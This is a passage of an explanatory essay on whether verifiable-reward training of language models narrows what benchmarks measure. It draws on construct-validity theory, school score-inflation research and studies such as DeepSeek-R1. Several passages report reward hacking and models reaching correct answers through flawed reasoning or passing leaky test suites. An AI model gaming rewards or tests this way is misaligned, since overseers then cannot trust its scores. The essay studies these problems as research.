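# Whether verifiable-reward training narrows what AI benchmarks measure

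## What a test score claims, and how verifiable-reward training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or verifiable-reward training, trains language models on tasks that a program can grade. The model makes many attempts at a task, the program checks each one against a known answer or a set of tests, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming, where attempts are easy to check. They measure the result with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and most benchmarks also consist of gradable tasks. Yet people commonly read the scores as measures of wider skills, such as "reasoning" or "coding ability". The gains from this training may extend to the wider skill or only to the part of it that a program can grade. Determining which is a measurement problem, and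 psychologists and educational testers have debated its general form since the 1950s.

A well-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained a base model (the model before the training under study) with verifiable rewards on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, not on the reasoning in between. On AIME 2024, a contest for strong American school students in which every answer is a whole number, the model's success rate at a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper also reports strong results in coding contests and on graduate-level science questions, and concludes that the results underscore "the effectiveness of RL in enhancing the reasoning capabilities" of language models.

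Counting correct answers shows that the model now solves more AIME problems, but the claim that it reasons better is an inference. That claim covers many skills AIME doesn't test, such as proving a general statement, finding the mistake in someone else's argument or noticing that a question has no answer. DeepSeek's researchers reported that R1-Zero remained limited at writing and open-domain question answering, which they attributed to the narrow focus of its training.

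### From a score to a skill

Mathematical reasoning is a construct, a skill or trait that testers can't observe directly and must infer from performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out what such an inference requires. Until then, testers had mostly validated a test by correlating it with an outside criterion. This works well when the criterion is what the tester cares about. For example, an employer can use a block-stacking test that predicts good work without knowing what the test measures. The method fails when no available criterion fully captures the quality being tested, as with "anxiety" or "reasoning".

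Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A psychologist can use this correlation to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if the psychologist offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that X measures academic ambition instead. The psychologist then needs further predictions from the theory of anxiety, such as that people with high scores will strike their friends as tense and that patients with anxiety disorders will score higher than other people. If X measured ambition, it should also correlate with social class and vocational aims, so finding no such correlation counts against that interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of expected relations, among constructs such as anxiety and between constructs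 and observations, a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of that construct.

The network has to be public. If one researcher counts only open assault as aggression and another also counts suppressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggression will persuade the first that it does not. Disputes over whether language models "reason" often have this form. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that anyone who attributes reasoning to a model based on a benchmark should state a theory of how reasoning relates to other capabilities. It also argues that this approach has the advantage of not requiring researchers to settle whether constructs really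 exist inside a model.

Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, also distinguish coaching that improves a pupil's intellectual work in school from coaching that improves only test-taking. If scores rise after the first kind, the test is working as a measure of intellectual functioning should. If they rise after the second, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. The same distinction applies to R1-Zero, because verifiable-reward training could improve its work across the rest of mathematics or only its test scores. A score that was a fair guide to the wider skill before training may not be one afterwards.

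Checking whether the model also improved on other tests of the same skill can mislead when the tests share a format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method for measuring it. A questionnaire about honesty, for example, picks up both honesty and people's habits in filling out questionnaires. They therefore asked for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is that tests of different traits don't agree too closely. To look for both at once, they tabulated the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. In the invented example that opens their paper, two distinct traits correlate at 0.51 when measured by the same method and at 0.22 when measured by different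 methods, and the gap indicates how much the shared method contributes.

Real data were often worse than invented data. Campbell and Fiske reexamined a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike of a test of "social intelligence". Three parts of the test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with the parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These correlations gave no evidence that the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

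A common method of testing language models is to have a program compare the model's short final answer with an answer key. Two mathematics benchmarks that use this method will agree partly because they share a format. If the training reward used the same format, a rise on both benchmarks is weak convergent evidence, and a rise on proofs graded by mathematicians would be stronger evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the two requirements to AI: scores on several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should share a signal, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that signal from other capabilities. A later section uses correlations across 56 benchmarks to test how far this holds.

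### Messick's six aspects and two threats

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gathered these kinds of evidence into one scheme. In *Validity*, Messick (1987) argued that construct validity is the only type of validity, and that content, prediction and the rest are lines of evidence for it. He developed this view in an influential 1989 chapter and later condensed it. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. A test therefore has no validity of its own. The same AIME score can support a claim about short-answer contest problems very well and a claim about mathematical reasoning rather badly.

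Messick divides the evidence into six aspects. The content aspect concerns whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, gives AIME as an example of a test that may leave some parts out. Contestants work without calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on them would not predict performance with larger numbers. The substantive aspect concerns whether test takers use the process the test is meant to measure. A test of reasoning assumes that they reach their answers by reasoning. Testers need evidence for this, because a model that writes an invalid derivation followed by the right number still gets a perfect score.

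The structural aspect requires that marks combine into a total in the same way that the parts of the skill combine. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of primary-school word problems, draws on both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, according to its makers, but it reports a single percentage, so strength in one can hide weakness in the other. Generalizability concerns whether an interpretation holds across other tasks, settings and groups. GSM8K also illustrates this, because models did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems.

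The external aspect covers how scores relate to other measures, including convergent and discriminant correlations, and to behaviour outside any test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, a framework for judging claims about AI, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might expect it to solve textbook linear algebra exercises too, and this can be checked directly. The claim that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning is much broader and needs more evidence. The consequential aspect, the last, covers the effects of interpreting and using scores. Salaudeen and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A benchmark that misses the risk could wrongly reassure regulators.

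Messick also named two ways an interpretation can go wrong, and thought both were at work in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons outside the construct, which can raise or lower them. Heavy reading demands make a science test harder for poor readers, however much science they know. Familiar material makes a test easier, as when a candidate in a sight-reading examination has already practised the piece.

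A benchmark score can understate or overstate a language model's ability. A benchmark that accepts answers only in a strict layout can mark down a model that knows the mathematics. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, can raise a score without a matching gain in ability. R1-Zero's gain on AIME is harder to interpret because DeepSeek rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Some of the gain could in principle come from learning to follow the layout rather than from getting better at mathematics.

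What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admitted that this is contentious. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what an American council of mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". Anyone who says that a model's mathematical reasoning has improved has to decide whether that skill includes writing a sound argument or only getting the right answer. Much of the disagreement over trained models comes from that decision, which data cannot settle.

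Not everyone accepts Messick's unified view. Newton and Shaw (2016), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, found no consensus in the field and described a standoff over how much the term should cover. James Popham and Michael Scriven wanted to keep social consequences or usefulness out of the definition. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), argues that what a score means and whether anyone should use it are separate questions that need separate evidence, and that nobody has produced the integrated judgement Messick described. By contrast, Shepard (2016), an education researcher, holds that validation should always address particular uses, though she too thinks Messick's fourfold table of meanings and uses was a mistake.

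Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose the most radical alternative in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In their view, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity. This definition is stricter than one based on a nomological network because it requires the attribute to be real.

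The dispute matters less for trained models than its intensity suggests, because it is mainly about consequences, and all sides still care what a score means. The causal definition is useful here because it lets us ask whether a model's score rose because its reasoning improved or because something else did.

### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed how far benchmark builders address these issues. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about every article. When two of them independently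 coded the same 46 articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of articles, but the standard was low, since an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could meet it. Fewer articles made the kind of comparison Campbell and Fiske had in mind, with 35.2% comparing the benchmark with others for similar skills and 31.2% comparing it with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

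Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon and measure nothing else, sample tasks that represent it, and disclose the limits of any reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and explicitly justify the benchmark's construct validity, from the definition down to the scoring code. Applying these recommendations to GSM8K, Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of performance on primary-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They want greater clarity where readers extend the result to "logical reasoning".

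The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, so it is a poor guide to some of the tests that developers of the most advanced models cite. Of the benchmarks it covers, 81.3% used exact matching, in which a program compares the output with a stored answer, and 40.7% used no other metric. Verifiable-reward training commonly grades attempts in the same way.

### How the training works

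A base model has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, but it needs further training to answer questions dependably. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses. The examples show the model every step, but it also learns to follow their pattern of reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers skipped this stage for R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

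Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score for the model's own outputs. When developers want helpful or pleasant responses, for which no answer key exists, they usually get the score from a reward model, a second model that is trained on human preferences between responses and rates each response as a whole. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, kept the objective of this older method but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The function gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. It might match a number against the answer key, run a program against unit tests, or check whether a response meets a formal constraint in the instruction.

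A verifier is narrower than a reward model and harder to fool. DeepSeek's researchers did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that large-scale training leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits the reward model's flaws. They did use reward models for DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, which also went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For helpfulness, they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged in place of people. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because they had found that using them for more steps led to reward hacking. Since a gain in R1 could come from any of several kinds of training, R1-Zero is the better case for judging verifiable rewards alone.

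The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 204, and the model writes eight responses, of which two end in 204. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, the binary scheme that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out. Each response then gets an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than its group:

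advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. A correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. This calculation uses the full group size of eight as the divisor for the variance, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Using seven instead would give +1.62 and −0.54. The advantages sum to zero across the group.

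The training then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. For each response, the algorithm divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the old one, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. A cap on the ratio removes the benefit of moving too far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new questions. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded attempts in total.

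Some questions affect training more than others under this scheme. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 in an evenly split group. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation biases training toward questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

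The calculation does not depend on the reasoning. If one of the two successful responses derives 204 correctly and the other makes an error halfway through but still writes 204, both get +1.73. The standard form of the algorithm gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces the faulty step as much as a sound one. If a response reasons well but makes a mistake in the last line, every token gets −0.58.

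*FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct attempts by various models at the start of reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), using the language model Claude to judge the reasoning, put the share at 26.28% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The flaws vary in seriousness. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies examples from a model trained on outcomes. In a mild one, the model computes x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value, so the final answer is still correct. In a more serious one, called a "miracle step", the model writes several confused lines and then gives the correct value, x = 1003, without justification.

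The training need not make reasoning worse. *FAPO* reports that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning become much rarer as training proceeds, which would be expected if sound methods reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. Early in training, these flawed successes help by giving the model some reward to build on. But they persist, and they still earn full reward. The verifier rewards good reasoning only to the extent that it produces more correct answers.

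In programming, the weak point is the set of tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on an imperfect set with training on a stricter one. With the imperfect tests, 8.82% of rewarded attempts were false positives, meaning programs that passed those tests but failed the stricter ones. An audit of 2,821 such cases confirmed that 47.57% were wrong programs, with an uncertainty interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest could include acceptable code that a faulty stricter test rejected, or code that ran out of time.

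The number of attempts affects what the results mean as well as how training works. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With two successes in eight attempts, the estimate of pass@1 is 25%. The estimate of pass@2 is 46%, because 13 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts include at least one success. R1-Zero's 77.9% on AIME is a pass@1 figure. DeepSeek also reports 86.7% using self-consistency, which takes the most frequent answer among several attempts. A correct answer that the model reaches only occasionally therefore does not count, as it would under pass@k.

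Two models with the same pass@1 of 25% can perform very differently when given more attempts. Suppose one has a 25% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while the other always solves a quarter of the questions and never solves the rest. With eight attempts per question, the first solves about 90% of the questions and the second still solves 25%. If training then raises the first model's pass@1 to 90%, its user is far better off, but most of the gain may be elicitation, which means getting a model to show ability it already had rather than giving it new ability. We can't tell how much of a rise in pass@1, such as R1-Zero's, is elicitation without giving the base model more attempts at the same problems.

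## When a higher score no longer means more of the skill

Giving the base model more attempts can show how much of a gain comes from eliciting skill it already had, but not whether the trained model also improved at the parts of the skill that the benchmark leaves out. Verifiable-reward training gives a particular reason to doubt that it did, because developers choose both training tasks and benchmark items that a program can grade.

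In a July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that developers can train AI to solve a task to the extent that the task has five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. According to Wei, nearly all popular benchmarks of the previous ten years had the first four. If a skill has parts that no program can grade, both the reward and the benchmark will tend to leave them out. Training can then raise the score by improving only the parts that the benchmark tests, and the score will not show that the other parts have not improved.

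In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy describes a loss of trust in benchmarks because they are "almost by construction verifiable environments" and therefore immediately open to RLVR, or to weaker methods that use synthetic data (Karpathy, 2025). He argues that teams at AI companies inevitably build training environments close to the small areas that benchmarks cover, and that their models' abilities spike in those areas. The review describes how this could happen but contains no measurements of how much it matters.

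Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without reinforcement learning. RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes that developers use benchmark numbers to choose their data, their training settings and the version they release. If they keep whatever raises the numbers, the model will suit the benchmarks even if nobody intends it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method for doing this deliberately. The method scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to rank the whole pool of pretraining data in the same way.

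### Score inflation in schools

Educational researchers have studied a similar problem in American schools, where officials increasingly reward or punish schools and teachers according to pupils' test scores. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized testing, warned that teachers tend to aim for the behaviour that a widely used test measures and neglect the behaviour they ultimately care about. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton argued in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001) that traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains when scores bring rewards or punishments. They proposed a framework for telling meaningful gains from inflated ones. Koretz describes the framework and later evidence in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015).

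The framework treats a test as a composite of performance elements, which are all the things that affect how well someone does on it. An element's test weight is how strongly it affects the score. Its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Most tests are short, so many elements that matter have a test weight of zero. For example, New York's eighth-grade algebra standards included working out angles formed by intersecting lines and understanding that arithmetic, algebra and graphs can represent the same information. Over four years, the state tested the first skill six times and never tested the second. Other elements, often including question format, affect the score but don't matter to the conclusion.

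Teachers can inflate scores by reallocation, which means moving time from material that the test neglects to material that it emphasizes. Pupils learn the emphasized material, so the score can be accurate for every element it covers and still overstate their command of the subject. Teachers can also inflate scores by coaching, which means concentrating on incidental features of the test. For example, some questions on Pythagoras's theorem use whole-number triangles such as 3:4:5, and a test-preparation book for Massachusetts pupils suggested memorizing the most common ones. A pupil who does this can answer those questions without understanding the theorem, so the score is misleading even for the element it covers. In verifiable-reward training, practising short-answer problems instead of proofs would resemble reallocation, and learning where to write the final answer would resemble coaching.

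A gain supports the wider conclusion only if it also appears on the elements the test left out. Researchers usually check this with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that teachers have less reason to prepare for. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced tests that carried rewards and sanctions for schools. Its legislature required the tests to reflect the framework of a national assessment, which made that assessment a good audit test. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the national one. After three years, the gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one. Most of the Kentucky tests asked pupils to write answers or perform tasks, so relying less on multiple choice did not prevent the problem.

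Koretz finds that such gaps are common and often very large, but not universal. A gap can also have innocent causes, such as one test matching the curriculum better than the other, so a small gap proves little.

### The same gain from different changes

The benchmark score alone can't distinguish a broad gain from a narrow one. Suppose mathematical reasoning has four equally important parts: calculating answers, turning a described situation into equations, writing proofs and finding errors in arguments. Each part then has an inference weight of 0.25. Suppose also that a benchmark gives them test weights of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The change in the benchmark score is the sum of each part's gain multiplied by its test weight, and the change in the skill is the same sum with the inference weights.

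If training raises the four parts by 30, 10, 0 and 0 points, the benchmark rises by (0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 10) = 26 points, and the skill rises by (30 + 10) ÷ 4 = 10 points. The table compares this with two other changes. It also includes an audit test that covers only proofs and finding errors, weighted equally.

| Change in the four parts | Benchmark | Skill | Audit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30, +10, 0, 0 | +26 | +10 | 0 |
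| +26, +26, +26, +26 | +26 | +26 | +26 |
| +30, +10, −5, −5 | +26 | +7.5 | −5 |

The benchmark score rises by 26 points in every row, and more questions of the same kind would only make that figure more precise. A second benchmark with similar coverage would not help much either. If its weights were 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, its score would rise by 22 points in the first and last rows and by 26 in the middle one, and a researcher might take the 22-point rise as confirmation of a broad gain.

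All these cases assume that the score is accurate for each part it covers. Coaching would make the overstatement worse. If 5 of the 30 points in the first row came from learning the answer format, the benchmark score would still rise by 26 points, but the skill would rise by only (25 + 10) ÷ 4 = 8.75.

### Three claims about narrowing

People who say that training has made benchmarks narrow could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. They could mean that the benchmark was narrow from the start, that training improved only part of the skill, or that the score has become a worse guide to the parts of the skill the benchmark doesn't test.

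Whether the benchmark was narrow from the start depends on its content. In the example, it is narrow in every row, including the one where the whole skill improves. To show that a benchmark is narrow, a researcher would compare its questions with a definition of the skill and find that important parts are missing or have too little weight. Evidence that the questions sample all the important parts in reasonable proportion would refute the claim. The researcher can make this comparison without a trained model but needs agreement on what the skill includes, and Koretz notes that different users of a score often have different conclusions in mind.

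The claim that training improves only part of the skill is causal, so testing it requires an experiment. Researchers would test one base model before and after training, on both the sampled parts of the skill and the neglected ones. A large gain on the sampled parts with little or no gain on the neglected ones would support the claim, and comparable gains on both would refute it. Comparing gains requires care, because 10 points on a difficult proof test may represent more progress than 26 on a short-answer test. A small audit test may also miss a real gain, so finding no gain is weak evidence unless the test was large enough to detect one.

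The neglected parts are often those that programs can't grade, so the audit may need human judges. In *rip classic benchmarks*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, suggests submitting AI work where people already judge one another's work, such as best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story competitions. Such tests would be messier, but less like the training reward. Koretz and a colleague proposed a cheaper design for schools, which mixes unfamiliar questions into the ordinary test and treats a gap between scores on the two kinds as a sign of inflation. How unfamiliar the questions should be is still unclear, because inflation carries over to questions that are too similar to the old ones, while questions that are too different test something else.

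The last claim, that the score has become a worse guide to the untested parts, concerns measurement invariance. A test has this property if the same score means the same level of the construct in different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition, which comes from the psychometrician Meredith:

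F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the level of the skill being measured, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that models with the same level of skill have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose each untrained model is equally good at all four parts of the skill. Training raises one of them from 50 on every part to 80, 60, 50 and 50. Its skill is now 60, but it scores 76 on the benchmark. An untrained model at 60 on every part has the same skill and scores 60. Two equally skilled models are therefore 16 points apart, which violates Meredith's condition. Anyone who used the untrained models to interpret the trained model's 76 would expect it to score 76 on proofs too, but it would score 50.

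Researchers could test this claim by comparing models that have the same benchmark score, some with verifiable-reward training and some without. If the trained models do worse on the parts of the skill that the benchmark doesn't test, invariance has failed. If one line relating benchmark scores to performance on those parts fits both groups, the claim is wrong. One line could fit both even if the training improves only part of the skill, because earlier improvements, such as making models larger, might have been just as lopsided. In that case, the score was always a poor guide to the rest of the skill and is no worse now.

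The consequences also depend on how uniform the training is. If it inflated every model's score by 16 points, users could subtract 16, and rankings among the trained models would remain correct. If developers train to different degrees, which seems more realistic, no single correction works and the rankings become unreliable too. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight. A developer could raise a model's average by training it on law, but they argue that it would be absurd to say its "general intelligence" had increased. They conclude that nobody can take invariance between language models for granted.

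Individual questions can also reveal the problem. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes analyzing language models for differential item functioning, in which a question behaves differently for groups with the same ability. Koretz and McCaffrey, in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (2005), explored adapting these techniques to distinguish real gains in schools from inflation. An ordinary correlation between two tests is a poor substitute because it does not register a general rise in scores on one of them. In Kentucky, the correlation between the state test and the audit test stayed stable while scores on the state test became severely inflated.

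### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), an early study of language models, found that preparation for the evaluation tasks could account for large differences between models. The researchers use "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, such as adding questions and answers to the pretraining data or choosing the data by how it affects benchmark scores. They distinguish this practice from contamination and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

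Researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU and on the word problems of GSM8K. With equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each older model, and the copies outscored the originals by a margin similar to the newer models' initial lead. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals removed that difference.

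On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models showed no apparent advantage under the usual scoring, which does not present the options as a multiple-choice question. An advantage appeared when the researchers recast the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style. Practice with multiple choice would produce this pattern, and memory of particular questions is unlikely to explain it. That part of the lead therefore looks like what Koretz calls coaching.

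A model's lead on a benchmark may reflect real skill even if it disappears after other models receive similar training. If one pupil studies algebra for a year and another catches up by taking the same course, the first pupil was still better at algebra before then. The older models may have learned some mathematics from the 600,000 mathematics examples, as well as being prepared for GSM8K. The experiment shows that task-related training caused the difference, but it doesn't test whether that training also improved the parts of mathematical reasoning that GSM8K doesn't measure.

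In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) evaluated 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. Average agreement between pairs of benchmarks on how the models ranked, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This suggests that unequal preparation had been distorting comparisons, as someone who doubts measurement invariance would expect. But once preparation was equal, a ranking on one benchmark was a good guide to the ranking on another, which gives some support to the view that narrow tests measure something broad. The models had at most 14 billion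 parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so part of the agreement may reflect a shared method.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models with verifiable-reward training. Supervised fine-tuning was a poor equalizer for reasoning tasks, because accuracy on one mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the fine-tuning data. They used a short course of reinforcement learning instead. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and is rewarded when its response matches the majority of its own attempts.

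In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with further training led the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After every model received the same short training, that lead almost disappeared, but a version trained on outputs from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage. Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. When they trained the models on half of a benchmark, scores on the other half were nearly the same, so the models were not simply adapting to particular questions.

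The result is good evidence that the base model needed little help to reach those scores, which favours the view that training elicits existing ability rather than adding new ability. It is weaker evidence about narrowing, because the short course is itself reinforcement learning for short-answer mathematics. The base model caught up after a small amount of training similar to what the other models had received. The comparison would not detect whether the longer training also improved those models' proofs.

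Developers have an incentive to tune their models for a benchmark whether or not the gains reflect more of the skill. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models this as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing its own. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, then under mild conditions there is a unique equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. That would make the comparison between models fairer, but it would not make a narrow test measure a wider range of skills.

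### Why the score may still track the skill

One objection to the narrowing argument is that, although the verifier checks only the answer, a model may need methods common to all reasoning to solve hard problems correctly. Karpathy, despite distrusting benchmarks, describes models under this training learning to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they work something out. A lawyer checking a contract or a mathematician writing a proof needs these habits too. If training strengthens them, the gain will spread to parts of the skill that no program grades, as in the row of the table where every part rises by 26.

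A test can also leave out much of a skill and still track it, as long as the parts it samples rise and fall with the parts it doesn't. Koretz accepts that when little depended on the results, incomplete sampling mainly caused measurement error and usually modest disagreements between tests, and did not fundamentally threaten conclusions about pupils. In machine learning, Salaudeen and colleagues observe that methods which improve results on several benchmarks also tend to improve them on new, real-world tasks. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that rankings of image-recognition models often hold when the test set changes, but they add that the accuracy figures can change a great deal and that the rankings are stable only when the models have been trained on the same data. Different developers' language models rarely are.

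The comparison with schools may also exaggerate the danger. A school day has a fixed length, so time spent on tested material is taken from something else, whereas a developer can add verifiable-reward training to what the model has already learned. But developers' budgets are limited too, and Karpathy reports that in 2025 this training used computation originally intended for pretraining. The training also changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so it could still cause losses like those in the table's last row.

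An essay on the forum LessWrong, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, argues that a model's underlying capability at tasks such as proposing research ideas may build up without making it noticeably more useful, and then appear to emerge suddenly. If so, a flat result on an audit test could understate what training has done. But the argument needs support from measurements of partial progress, because without them it could be used to explain away any failure to improve.

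The disagreement is therefore about whether verifiable-reward training that improves one part of a skill also improves the others. High correlations between benchmarks do not show that it does, although they are often taken to, because they come from comparing models that differ in size, data and much else. Tall people tend to be heavier than short people, but someone who gains weight does not grow taller. Similarly, models that are better at short-answer problems may also be better at proofs, but training a model on short-answer problems may leave its proofs unchanged.

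## Training on mathematics alone: two studies that disagree

In mid-2025 two groups trained models on short-answer mathematics alone to see what else would improve. They reached opposite conclusions, though their scores differ less than their conclusions do. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that a model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning (RL) also improved at programming, science questions and several tasks that need little reasoning. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found that gains from verifiable rewards were mostly limited to the training domains and did not extend to fields such as law and finance.

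### The same problems, taught in two ways

Huan and colleagues first compared more than 20 released models with the models they were trained from. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models they list as trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored lower than their starting models, while five of the six trained by RL scored higher. But seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well, while all six RL models started from base models, which had less of that skill to lose. The one RL model that scored lower, DAPO-Qwen-32B, also made the largest gain of the six on the AIME 2024 contest, from 10.7% to 57.0%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 83.8% to 59.8%.

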